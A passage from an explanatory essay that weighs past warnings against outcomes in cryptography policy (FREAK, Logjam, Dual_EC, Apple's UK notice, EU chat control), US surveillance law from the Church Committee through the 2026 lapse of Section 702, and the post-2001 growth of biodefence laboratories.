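Many web servers went on accepting export-grade keys long after 2000, usually because nobody had switched the option off. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK that exploited this. An attacker between a browser and a website altered their opening exchange so that the website offered a 512-bit RSA key. Faulty browsers accepted it, although they had requested a stronger one. The attacker could then break the key for about $100 of rented computing time and read or change the traffic. University of Michigan researchers initially found in scans that about 37% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable.

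That May, another team disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, a different method of agreeing on keys. It affected about 8% of the secure sites among the million most popular. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so after one week of preparation, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

These results show that a restriction meant for foreigners in the 1990s was still endangering Americans and others 15 years after its repeal. However, nobody has publicly shown that criminals or spies used either attack before browser makers and website owners fixed the flaws. An eavesdropper would leave little trace, so some attacks may have gone undetected. The cryptographers were right in 1996 about how weak the keys were, but their warning of actual abuse was only partly borne out.

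### Intruders in the wiretap systems

No government has built key escrow on the scale the eleven specialists had in mind in 1997, so their warning about stolen escrow keys remains untested. The nearest evidence comes from telephone networks, which many governments require to include equipment for lawful wiretaps.

For ten months in 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped the mobile phones of about 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister and the ministers of defence and justice. Investigators found that the intruders had planted software in Vodafone Greece's telephone switches, which activated the wiretapping functions that the manufacturer had built in for the police. The intruders did not have to break any encryption. Abelson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the culprits were still unknown. They added that the NSA had tested switches built to meet government wiretapping requirements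 and found security problems in every one. They predicted that requiring access in more products would lead to more such cases.

The largest recent test came from Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links to China's Ministry of State Security. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the group broke into hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon, in search of phone records and intelligence on senior American officials. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers had reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. The following month the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, confirmed part of this, saying the hackers had copied some information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests.

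Investigators have not shown that the spies entered through the wiretap systems, and American networks had many other faults. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the government learned four years ago that general weaknesses in the networks had created a "perilous" situation. CISA withheld the report containing that warning, according to iTnews' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. The 2015 prediction was therefore partly correct. Foreign spies did obtain material that existed because of lawful wiretapping, but they might have entered the networks even if CALEA had never passed.

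The intrusions changed official advice. In December 2024 a senior CISA official told Americans that "encryption is your friend", and the agency advised people at high risk, such as senior officials, to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. The FBI instead recommended "responsibly managed encryption", its term for encryption that a company can still open when a court orders it to. The bureau had not abandoned its old position, but another agency was now recommending the kind of product that the FBI had spent years trying to limit.

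### Dual_EC and Juniper

Another case involved a flaw in a generator of the random numbers from which computers make encryption keys. An attacker who can predict these numbers can work out the keys. NIST approved the generator, called Dual_EC, in 2006, and the NSA had helped to write it. Dual_EC uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve. At each step it takes a secret number *s* and uses *s* × *Q* to produce its public output and *s* × *P* to produce the next secret number.

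In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out a danger in this design. Whoever chose the points might know a number *d* for which *P* = *d* × *Q*. That person could recover *s* × *Q* from a little of the output and multiply it by *d* to get *s* × *P*, which gives the generator's next secret number and therefore all its later output. The output would look random to anyone who did not know *d*. The researchers did not claim that the NSA knew such a number. In 2013 the New York Times, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the agency had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST withdrew it the following year.

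Juniper Networks had meanwhile put Dual_EC in its firewalls with its own *Q*. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in them. Outside researchers established that somebody had replaced Juniper's *Q* with another point in 2012, and that this would have let the intruder decrypt the traffic of customers' private networks. Juniper later told members of Congress that a foreign government was responsible but did not name it. What the intruder read remains unknown. This partly bore out the warning of 2007, and it should trouble anyone who favours secret access for their own side, because changing a single constant was enough to give somebody else control of it.

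### What encryption has cost investigators

The FBI's 1992 forecast proved wrong, but officials have continued for years to warn that investigators are "going dark", meaning that they can obtain a court order but not the evidence. Annual federal reports on wiretaps allow a rough check of this claim. Blaze reports that in 2010 investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never prevented them from recovering the evidence. He explains that the police adapted, since almost every encrypted message exists in readable form on somebody's phone or computer, where investigators can look for it.

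His figures date from before the major messaging services encrypted everything by default. By 2019 the same annual reports recorded encryption in more than 400 wiretaps, and investigators failed to decipher most of them. That number probably understates the problem, since police who know a suspect uses an encrypted app may not bother to ask for a wiretap. But the number does not measure how many cases collapsed, because investigators often have other evidence.

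The FBI has overstated how many locked phones it could not open. It said repeatedly that the number was nearly 7,800 in 2017, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many phones more than once. The Washington Post reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. In the best-known dispute over a locked phone, the FBI asked a court in 2016 to make Apple help unlock the phone of a man who, with his wife, had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI said it could not open the phone without Apple's help, but dropped the request when an outside firm opened it.

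The broader warning, that strong encryption would keep evidence from investigators, has therefore proved partly correct. The harm has grown since 2010, but investigators have not lost access to evidence nearly as widely as the FBI predicted. After more than 30 years of debate, neither American nor British officials have published a reliable count of the investigations that failed because of encryption.

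### Britain's demand on Apple

Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional feature that keeps the keys to a customer's online storage on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read most of the data even when it receives a lawful request. By February 2025 the British government had served Apple with a *technical capability notice*, a secret order to maintain the ability to provide access. Apple then withdrew the feature in Britain. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, thinks the withdrawal effectively complied with the notice. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that customers elsewhere could still turn the feature on in November 2026.

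American politicians objected that the demand would expose Americans' data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. Six weeks later the Financial Times reported a new order. It covered only British users, according to Constantin (2026) in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*. Apple began a second legal challenge in July 2026. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty had filed their own case in March 2025, according to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*.

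Citing national security, ministers would neither confirm nor deny the notice for almost two years. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges in the secrecy dispute, cite a letter in which two members of Congress complained that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general but not Congress. On 19 November 2026 the judges confirmed that the notice existed and found that the government had not shown that confirming it would harm national security. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes their remark that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew.

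A government spokesperson then defended the notice openly. A judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home or car, the spokesperson told Martin, and "the online world is no different." The comparison is fair as to legal authority but weaker as a description of the technology, because a warrant to search one house does not oblige builders to keep a key to every house. The secrecy muted objections while it lasted, though newspaper leaks limited the effect. The warning that intruders would abuse such access remains untested in this case, since Apple is not known to have built a new way in. But British customers have already lost a protection against hackers that Apple still offers in other countries. A hearing on whether the notice is lawful should follow in the first half of 2027.

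### Message scanning in the European Union

The dispute in the EU has the same form, though the stated threat is child sexual abuse rather than a foreign power. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could have made companies scan even encrypted messages for images of abuse. The most likely method was *client-side scanning*, in which software on the phone checks a message before encrypting it. A group of cryptographers and security researchers, including several who wrote *Keys under doormats*, had argued in 2021 that such scanning amounts to mass interception carried out on everyone's devices.

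Opponents have since won significant concessions. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes a report that the member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their position in November 2025. In July 2026, they adopted temporary rules that let companies scan voluntarily but exempt end-to-end encrypted apps, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Supporters of scanning also have serious arguments. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection body, which considers matching known images effective and compatible with privacy. It also cites a Spanish diplomat who said that campaigners had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok.

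Negotiators reopened the question of encryption in the last days of talks on permanent rules. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the European Parliament wants companies to search only the messages of particular suspects, and only with a judge's approval. Ireland, which was chairing the talks for the governments, proposed instead to remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could open the way to client-side scanning, according to Reuter (2026) in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Breyer (2026), a longtime campaigner against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning altogether. Negotiators hoped to finish on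 8 December 2026. The warnings about scanning encrypted messages are untested because the EU's temporary rules do not allow such scanning.

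## After September 2001: mass surveillance to prevent terrorism

The best argument for surveillance is that police and intelligence agencies can stop an attack only if they learn of it beforehand. But surveillance powers have also let American officials spy on people who threatened nobody, as the Senate's Church Committee documented a generation before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), describes programmes that began with limited goals, such as catching foreign spies, and grew into what witnesses called "vacuum cleaners".

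Between 1953 and 1973 the CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters. The NSA obtained millions of private telegrams under a secret arrangement with three telegraph companies, and FBI headquarters built up more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The FBI spent over 25 years looking for Communist connections in the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, although a report from the first year had said the group tended to avoid Communist activities. Army intelligence sent agents to a children's Halloween party in Washington because it thought a local dissident might be there.

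The Church Committee accepted that intelligence work had sometimes prevented bombings and foreign spying. But a witness who had coordinated a 1970 plan for more illegal surveillance described how easily officials could move from watching a "kid with a bomb" to watching one with a picket sign, and then one whose bumper sticker supported a candidate they opposed. In 1924 Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone had warned that a secret police might become a menace to free government. The committee considered his warning confirmed, and its evidence supports that conclusion.

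In a television interview in August 1975, Church said the NSA's ability to monitor foreign communications was important, but he also warned that it "at any time could be turned around on the American people", who would then have no privacy left. Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Until then, presidents had approved national security wiretaps on their own authority. Under the new law, the government needed a warrant from a special court to wiretap a suspected spy or terrorist inside the United States. The court sat in secret and normally heard only from the government.

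### The Patriot Act and a secret order

Six weeks after the 2001 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act by 357 votes to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. Before the act, the FBI could demand records from only four kinds of business, including car rental firms, and needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign agent. Section 215 let it ask the FISA court for "any tangible things" from anybody, so long as it said they were for an authorised investigation.

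Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat, cast the only Senate vote against the act. He warned that Section 215 would let the government go on a "fishing expedition" for information about virtually anyone. Two weeks earlier, senators had rejected his amendment to narrow the section by 89 votes to 8. Tom Daschle, the Democratic majority leader, had urged them to reject it, saying his objection was procedural because he wanted to protect a bill already agreed with the White House. The vote is therefore weak evidence that senators had weighed Feingold's warning and judged terrorists the greater danger. They were in a hurry because of the attacks, and few wanted to reopen the text.

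By then, President George W. Bush had secretly gone further. In October 2001 he ordered the NSA to collect the contents of certain international calls and emails without warrants, along with bulk *metadata*, which for a phone call means the numbers involved, the time and the duration. *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) gives the history. It was issued by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews how counter-terrorism measures affect civil liberties. Bush cited an extraordinary emergency to justify the order and renewed it every month or two until 2007. In 2009, inspectors general reviewing the programme concluded that it had gradually become "more a permanent surveillance tool" than a temporary response to the attacks.

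### Total Information Awareness

A similar project failed when the public heard about it. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began work on Total Information Awareness, a system for searching huge collections of records, such as travel bookings and card payments, for patterns that might reveal terrorists preparing an attack. Its director was John Poindexter, a retired admiral whose conviction for lying to Congress in the Iran-Contra affair had been overturned on appeal. In November 2002 the columnist William Safire warned that the government would have a computerised dossier on every American.

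Officials defended the project as research into preventing another 11 September, and in May 2003 they renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness. But Congress had already restricted its use against Americans, and that summer Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon helped expose a related plan for a market in which traders would bet on events such as assassinations. Poindexter resigned, and in September 2003 Congress closed his office and cut off the funding.

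The defensive framing probably failed because critics could name the project, describe it and point to an unpopular director, while no agency yet depended on it. The NSA's bulk collection had none of these weaknesses, since hardly anyone knew it existed.

But a classified annex to the same spending law let research on some of the tools continue for use in foreign intelligence. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in National Journal that officials had moved major components to a research office at NSA headquarters under new names. The core system became "Basketball", and Genoa II, a set of tools to help analysts anticipate attacks, became "Topsail". Most of what the NSA later did with them is still secret. Safire's warning is untested, because Congress stopped the project before anyone could build the dossiers.

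### How almost every phone record became "relevant"

In December 2005 the New York Times revealed the warrantless wiretaps. Telephone companies that had been secretly supplying the NSA with call records became nervous and wanted the protection of a court order. Government lawyers looked for a law that could support one and chose Section 215.

Congress was debating that section at the time. In March 2006 it tried to address some of the criticism by requiring the FBI to show reasonable grounds for believing that the records it sought were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Nobody told the public that officials planned to use the section to collect records of nearly everyone's calls.

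In May the government argued to the FISA court that all these records were relevant, even though most had nothing to do with terrorism. Terrorists' calls were hidden among billions of others, it said, and analysts could find them only by tracing contacts through a complete set of records. Its lawyers added that the court should defer to the executive branch's judgement about threats to national security. A judge approved the request in a ten-page order that did not explain how the law allowed it. No FISA judge published an explanation until August 2013.

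The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board called this reading of "relevant" circular and unlimited, which seems right. If records become relevant because the government wants to search them in bulk, the word excludes nothing. Congress had added it as a safeguard, but the lawyers used a national security argument to remove its effect. Defensive framing thus muted Feingold's warning more clearly in 2006 than in the hurried votes of 2001.

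The court did limit what NSA analysts could do with the records. They had to begin with a number for which they had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorism. From there they could follow calls three steps outward. The Board worked out how far this reached if each phone had 75 contacts that had not yet appeared in the search:

- At the first step, the analyst sees the 75 numbers in contact with the suspect's phone.
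- At the second, each of those has 75 new contacts, which gives 75 × 75 = 5,625 numbers.
- At the third, the total grows by another 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers.

The NSA could therefore get the records of more than 420,000 phones from one suspicious number. It started from nearly 300 numbers in 2012, which at that rate would have given it the records of over 120 million phones. This is an upper estimate because suspects share contacts. That year, the court approved an automated system that put all these results in a separate database, where analysts could search for anyone without first showing suspicion.

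In 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had for a time broken even the starting rule. Every day it had checked new phone records against a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had met the required standard. The Board blamed such violations on the programme's size and complexity and found no evidence of bad faith.

### Wyden, Udall and the official denials

Wyden and Mark Udall, a Democrat from Colorado, learned of the programme as members of the Senate Intelligence Committee but could not legally describe it. On 26 May 2011, as the Senate prepared to extend Section 215, both warned that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the law. Wyden said that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they discovered it. The Senate approved the extension by 72 votes to 23.

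At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." He later apologised for an answer he called "clearly erroneous" and said he had been thinking of a different programme. Clapper could not have confirmed a classified programme in public, but he could have declined to answer, and Wyden's office had sent him the question the day before.

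On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published the first story based on documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. It revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, which the government soon confirmed. Wyden and Udall had been right about the secret interpretation, but secrecy had weakened their warning because other senators could not discuss the facts in public and Clapper had denied them. Public anger was less widespread than Wyden had expected. In a Pew Research Center poll that June, 56% of Americans said it was acceptable for the NSA to track phone records to investigate terrorism.

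Feingold's 2001 warning also proved correct, since the government had used Section 215 to collect information about virtually everyone. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section had never authorised this. Church's warning proved partly correct. The NSA had turned its collection on the American public, but the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board saw no evidence that officials were using the phone records to blackmail, harass or intimidate anyone.

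### What the phone records achieved

General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told Congress in June 2013 that the surveillance programmes Edward Snowden exposed had helped to prevent more than 50 terrorist events. The intelligence agencies listed 54 successes. Section 215 of the Patriot Act had played a part in 12, which the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined using classified records.

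The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In five of the 12 cases, the records had helped to show that a foreign plot or suspect had no American connection. This can save investigators time, but the Board doubted that this benefit justified collecting everyone's records. In most of the other cases, the NSA had only confirmed what the FBI had learned independently.

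Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA had intercepted emails in which an unknown person in the United States asked an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan about mixing explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. He abandoned the attack when he realised the authorities were watching him. The phone records' only concrete contribution was a number belonging to an accomplice whom the FBI already knew about.

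The best example for the programme's defenders was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, whom a jury convicted in 2013 of sending money to al-Shabaab, a Somali terrorist group. An NSA report on his phone number had led the FBI to reopen an old investigation of him. The Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway, and he was not planning an attack. In 2020 another appeals court upheld his conviction but ruled that the collection had been illegal. It added that the classified evidence did not support any suggestion in officials' public statements that the phone records were important to the case.

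Alexander and others also argued that the programme could have exposed one of the 11 September hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, who had phoned an al-Qaeda house in Yemen from San Diego. But the NSA already knew the Yemeni number and could have asked American companies who was calling it. The CIA also knew that al-Mihdhar had a visa, but it failed to tell the FBI. Because the agencies were not sharing what they knew, collecting more information would not necessarily have helped.

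Two of the Board's five members disagreed that the programme was illegal and should end. Some officials also compared it to fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house never burns down. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who judges the programme only by the plots it has stopped. It is less persuasive given that the programme required five years of records on nearly every citizen, and that the Board's majority saw little reason to expect better results later.

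Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Phone companies kept their own records, and the NSA could request those within two steps of a suspicious number. The agency shut down this smaller system in 2019 after technical problems. According to a later Board study, it had cost $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation.

### Section 702

The emails that exposed Zazi came from a different kind of surveillance with a much better record. Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. The FISA court approves the general rules each year but not the individual targets. The NSA chooses an email address or phone number, and a company such as Google hands over the messages. The agency had about 89,000 targets in 2013 and more than 290,000 in 2024.

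The Board's second report, issued in July 2014, found that the core of this programme was lawful and valuable. In about 30 cases, the government had first learned of a terrorist or plot through Section 702, and in about 20 more the programme had helped existing investigations. The Board thought that the subway plot might have succeeded without Section 702. Officials have since credited the law with helping to find Hajji Iman, a leader of Islamic State whom American forces killed in 2016, and with stopping a planned attack on critical infrastructure in the United States in 2023. The public cannot check most such claims, but the Board saw classified evidence for the earlier ones, and it had previously rejected the government's claims about phone records.

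When the NSA collects a foreigner's email, it also collects what Americans wrote to that person, and the FBI can then search part of the collection for those Americans by name without a warrant. In 2012 Wyden and Udall warned that this loophole could let the government search for the communications of many Americans. That December the Senate renewed the law and voted 52 to 43 against Wyden's proposal to make officials estimate how many Americans' messages they had collected. Supporters of the law said that oversight was already strict and that a lapse would endanger the country.

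The FBI's rules allowed a search only if it was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. A FISA court opinion released in May 2023 revealed that the bureau had broken these rules more than 278,000 times in a few years. Its employees had searched for crime victims, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, 133 people arrested during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. An analyst said that foreigners were trying to influence the candidate's campaign, but only eight of the search terms had a sufficient connection to such activity. Another opinion, released that July, described improper searches for a US senator and a state judge who had complained about a police chief.

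The 2012 warning therefore proved correct. It was also muted, because senators had accepted safeguards that did not work and cited the danger of a lapse when they refused to strengthen them. Many of the searches seem to have been careless, with agents running names through every database they could. This carelessness excuses the agents more than the system, because the people they searched for included protesters and political donors, much as in the Church Committee's day.

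The FBI began tightening its procedures in 2021. In the year to November 2021, it had made as many as 3.4 million searches for Americans, many of them to identify victims of a Russian hacking campaign. By 2024 the number had fallen to about 5,500. *Don't hand Trump warrantless mass surveillance powers in year-end defense budget!*, a petition by the campaign group Demand Progress, cites a report that searches then rose by 35% under the bureau's new director, Kash Patel. The petition does not mention that, if so, the total was still far below the 2021 figure.

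Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in April 2024. An amendment to require a warrant for most searches for Americans' communications failed in the House in a 212–212 tie, after the White House argued that it would keep the FBI from finding threats in information the government already lawfully held. The new law banned searches intended only to find evidence of ordinary crime, but let officials use Section 702 to vet any foreigner travelling to the United States. Later that year, a federal judge in New York ruled that the FBI had violated the Constitution by searching for a terrorism suspect's messages without a warrant.

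### The lapse of 2026

The law was due to expire again in April 2026, and President Trump wanted it renewed without changes. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that Republican leaders lost votes on a five-year renewal and an 18-month renewal, and that Congress settled for a ten-day extension. The House then passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate would not take it up, according to The Washington Times (2026). Both chambers instead extended the law to 12 June.

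Trump made agreement harder by choosing Bill Pulte, a loyal housing official with no intelligence background, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Democratic support collapsed. In the Senate, seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). The House also failed to pass one on 11 June (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and the law expired the next day.

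Many of the Democrats who changed their minds had for years accepted terrorism as a reason for surveillance, and seem to have objected mainly to the person who would control it. Church had similarly said in 1975 that a capability safe in one government's hands could be dangerous in another's. The Oversight Board could offer little reassurance, because Trump had dismissed three of its members in January 2025 and left it without a quorum.

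The surveillance itself did not stop. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) explains that existing court orders let the agencies continue it until 17 March 2027. Officials' predictions that a lapse would leave the country exposed are therefore untested. In November the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were trying to renew the law before the newly elected Congress took office. *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026) announced a letter from 27 groups asking leaders not to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Wyden still wanted a warrant requirement and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

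### Airline passengers and protesters

The US government has put other counter-terrorism data to new uses more quietly. Since 2009 airlines have sent passengers' names and birth dates to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which compares them with terrorist watch lists. In December 2025 the New York Times revealed that the TSA had been giving passenger lists to immigration officers several times a week since March, so that they could find travellers with deportation orders and arrest them at airports. One of those arrested was Any Lucía López Belloza, a 19-year-old student on her way from Boston to surprise her family at Thanksgiving. Officers deported her to Honduras despite a judge's order, and the government later admitted that deporting her was a mistake.

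Immigration officers may lawfully look for people whom a judge has ordered deported, and the government argued that such travellers had no right to be in the country. But airlines had collected the data to keep bombers off planes. Civil liberties groups had warned of this kind of function creep in 2003, when the TSA proposed an earlier screening system that might also have been used to catch criminals. The agency dropped that plan and adopted the narrower one, but more than 20 years later the warning partly came true through a different system.

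The evidence about protesters is less direct. At a trial in July 2025, a senior Homeland Security official testified that his office had moved analysts from counter-terrorism and other work to compile reports on foreign students and academics who had taken part in pro-Palestinian protests. The analysts took most of the names from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that lists critics of Israel. The testimony did not show that they had searched data gathered under Section 702. In September 2025, the judge ruled that the government had violated the protesters' right to free speech.

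In January 2026 a masked immigration officer in Maine told a woman who was filming him that she was going into a "database" and was now considered a domestic terrorist. The Department of Homeland Security denied that it kept any such database.

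## After the 2001 anthrax letters: the growth of biodefence laboratories

In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and to two Democratic senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Twenty-two people caught anthrax and five of them died. Civilian biodefence spending rose from $414 million in 2001 to $7.6 billion in 2005, about a third of it for Project BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* cites another count, in which spending rose from $690 million in 2001 to $5.4 billion in 2008. The totals probably differ because analysts have to decide which health and farming programmes count as biodefence, but spending rose more than sevenfold on either count.

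### How many laboratories, and how many people

American guidelines rank laboratory precautions in four biosafety levels, and the top two count as high containment. Level 3 is for germs that can spread through the air and may kill. Level 4 is for germs such as Ebola, which workers handle in air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, gathered most of the available figures on such laboratories in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009).

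| | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 laboratories in operation | 5 (2000) | 7 (2009), with more planned |
| Level 3 laboratories in state public health systems | 69 (2001) | 139 (2003) |
| Level 3 laboratories registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | 415 (2004) | 1,362 (2008) |
| People the CDC had cleared to work with the most dangerous germs | 8,335 (2004) | 10,365 (2008) |
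| CDC inspectors | 25 (2004) | 28 (2008) |

Nobody knows the true national figures for 2001. Before the letters, federal law regulated the transfer of listed germs between laboratories but not their possession, and full registration became compulsory only in November 2003. The 2004 counts therefore date from when the expansion was well under way. They also leave out level 3 laboratories that held no listed germs, which did not have to register. Some institutions counted each room as a laboratory, while others counted a whole suite as one.

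The figures for cleared staff conflict too. The CDC's figure of 10,365 excludes another 4,149 people whom the Department of Agriculture had cleared. Together they make about 14,500, but the Congressional Research Service put the total at 15,300 in February 2009. The remaining difference may be because the counts were made on different dates. While biodefence work grew overall, about 200 institutions destroyed their listed germs or gave them away to avoid registering.

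Oversight did not keep pace with the growth in laboratories. The CDC had one inspector for every 17 registered level 3 laboratories in 2004 and one for every 49 in 2008, and its budget for the programme fell from $14.2 million to $12.1 million.

### "More access means more risk"

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, and Nancy Connell argued in a January 2002 letter to Nature that giving more institutions access to potential germ weapons would make misuse more likely. Every new site would need staff, and any of them might steal a sample or learn skills that could help an attacker.

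GAO told Congress in 2007 that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. None of the twelve agencies that answered its survey was responsible for finding out. Two years later GAO found that this had not changed, and that agencies had built laboratories to meet their own perceived needs, without a national plan. Nobody could say whether the country had too few laboratories or more than it could run safely. No agency was responsible for assessing the threat from insiders. GAO called the initial lack of a plan understandable in an emergency, but by 2009 more than seven years had passed since the anthrax letters.

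The chance of a serious accident rises with the number of laboratories. Suppose each laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in any year, a figure chosen only for illustration. Its chance of avoiding one that year is 0.9999. If accidents are independent, the chance that *n* laboratories all avoid one for *t* years is 0.9999^(*n* × *t*), so the chance of at least one serious accident is 1 − 0.9999^(*n* × *t*).

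| Laboratories | Chance of at least one serious accident in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 415 | 4% | 34% |
| 1,362 | 13% | 74% |

Real laboratories differ in how dangerous they are. Some rarely handle deadly germs, and a new building may be safer than an old one, although GAO found that nobody had compared them. Accidents are also not independent, because many laboratories may rely on the same faulty procedure. The calculation also leaves out the severity of accidents, most of which do little harm. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories reported 727 thefts, losses and possible releases of listed germs to the CDC. Eleven workers became infected, but none died or passed the disease on. Experts told GAO that many minor incidents probably went unreported.

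### What the laboratories were for

Defenders of the expansion could cite the autumn of 2001, when laboratories had to test more than 100,000 samples for anthrax. The federal government wanted every state to have at least one laboratory that could handle dangerous germs, and by March 2009 every state did. Vaccine researchers also needed secure places to test their products on infected animals. Both kinds of laboratory would be useful in natural outbreaks, which are far more common than germ attacks.

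Some of these benefits arrived. When mpox spread around the world in 2022, health officials already had a vaccine that the American government had paid to develop in case of a smallpox attack. Biodefence money also helped produce the first licensed Ebola vaccine. These successes support the case for spending on vaccines more directly than the case for having so many laboratories. Detection has been less impressive. BioWatch, a network of air samplers that began operating in American cities in 2003, had raised more than 100 alarms by 2014, none of which involved an attack.

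### NBACC

The most controversial of the new laboratories was the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), which the Department of Homeland Security built at Fort Detrick, Maryland, home of the army's germ-defence institute. Its two jobs were forensic work, such as helping the FBI trace the source of a germ used in a crime, and threat assessment, the study of what an attacker could do.

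In a February 2004 presentation, one of the centre's leaders listed modifying, packaging and dispersing germs among its planned activities. Leitenberg, the former treaty negotiator James Leonard and Richard Spertzel, a former weapons inspector in Iraq, warned that other countries would see such work as weapons development under the name of threat assessment. Whether the Biological Weapons Convention bans an activity depends largely on its purpose, and much of the centre's work would be secret.

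Officials replied that everything the centre did would be defensive and that the department would check its projects against the treaty. This was a real safeguard, but the department would be judging its own work, and outsiders could not see the results. The warning remains untested because it concerned NBACC's classified research. The centre's published work has been harmless. In 2020, for example, its scientists measured how quickly sunlight, heat and humidity destroyed the coronavirus. Officials partly reduced the warning's effect by assuring foreign governments that the work was defensive and internally reviewed, though those governments could not check either claim.

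### Bruce Ivins

On 6 August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the man it believed had sent the letters. He had worked for 28 years at the army's germ-defence institute and had helped to develop an anthrax vaccine for soldiers. After the attacks the institute had asked him to analyse spores from the letters, and he had advised the FBI in the early months of its investigation. In 2003 he and two colleagues received the Defense Department's highest award for civilian employees. He killed himself in July 2008, when prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

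Investigators suggested that Ivins had feared for the future of his vaccine work and wanted to show that the country needed it. If they were right, a biodefence scientist set off the large expansion of biodefence by carrying out the kind of attack it was meant to prevent. Ivins is dead, however, and his motive remains conjecture. The FBI had previously pursued Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the institute. It later exonerated him, and the government agreed to pay him $5.8 million.

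The genetic evidence pointed to a flask of spores in Ivins's care, but many other people had had access to it. In February 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The committee did not consider the rest of the FBI's case, such as Ivins's late nights alone in the laboratory, and did not judge whether he was guilty. The Justice Department stood by its conclusion.

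The army's own inspection gave reason for concern, regardless of who sent the letters. Seven months after the attacks, inspectors found that anthrax had escaped from secure rooms into unprotected parts of Ivins's building. GAO quotes their finding that safety procedures were "lax and inadequately documented". Ivins had tested and cleaned a colleague's desk in December 2001 without recording the incident or telling his superiors.

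The case shows how much harm one insider might do, but it cannot confirm Ebright's prediction, because he made it after the letters were sent and it concerned laboratories that did not yet exist. That part of his warning has not been borne out, since no insider is known to have used germs from the new laboratories in an attack in more than 20 years. However, even a large increase in a small risk may produce no attack in that time.

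### Live anthrax in the post

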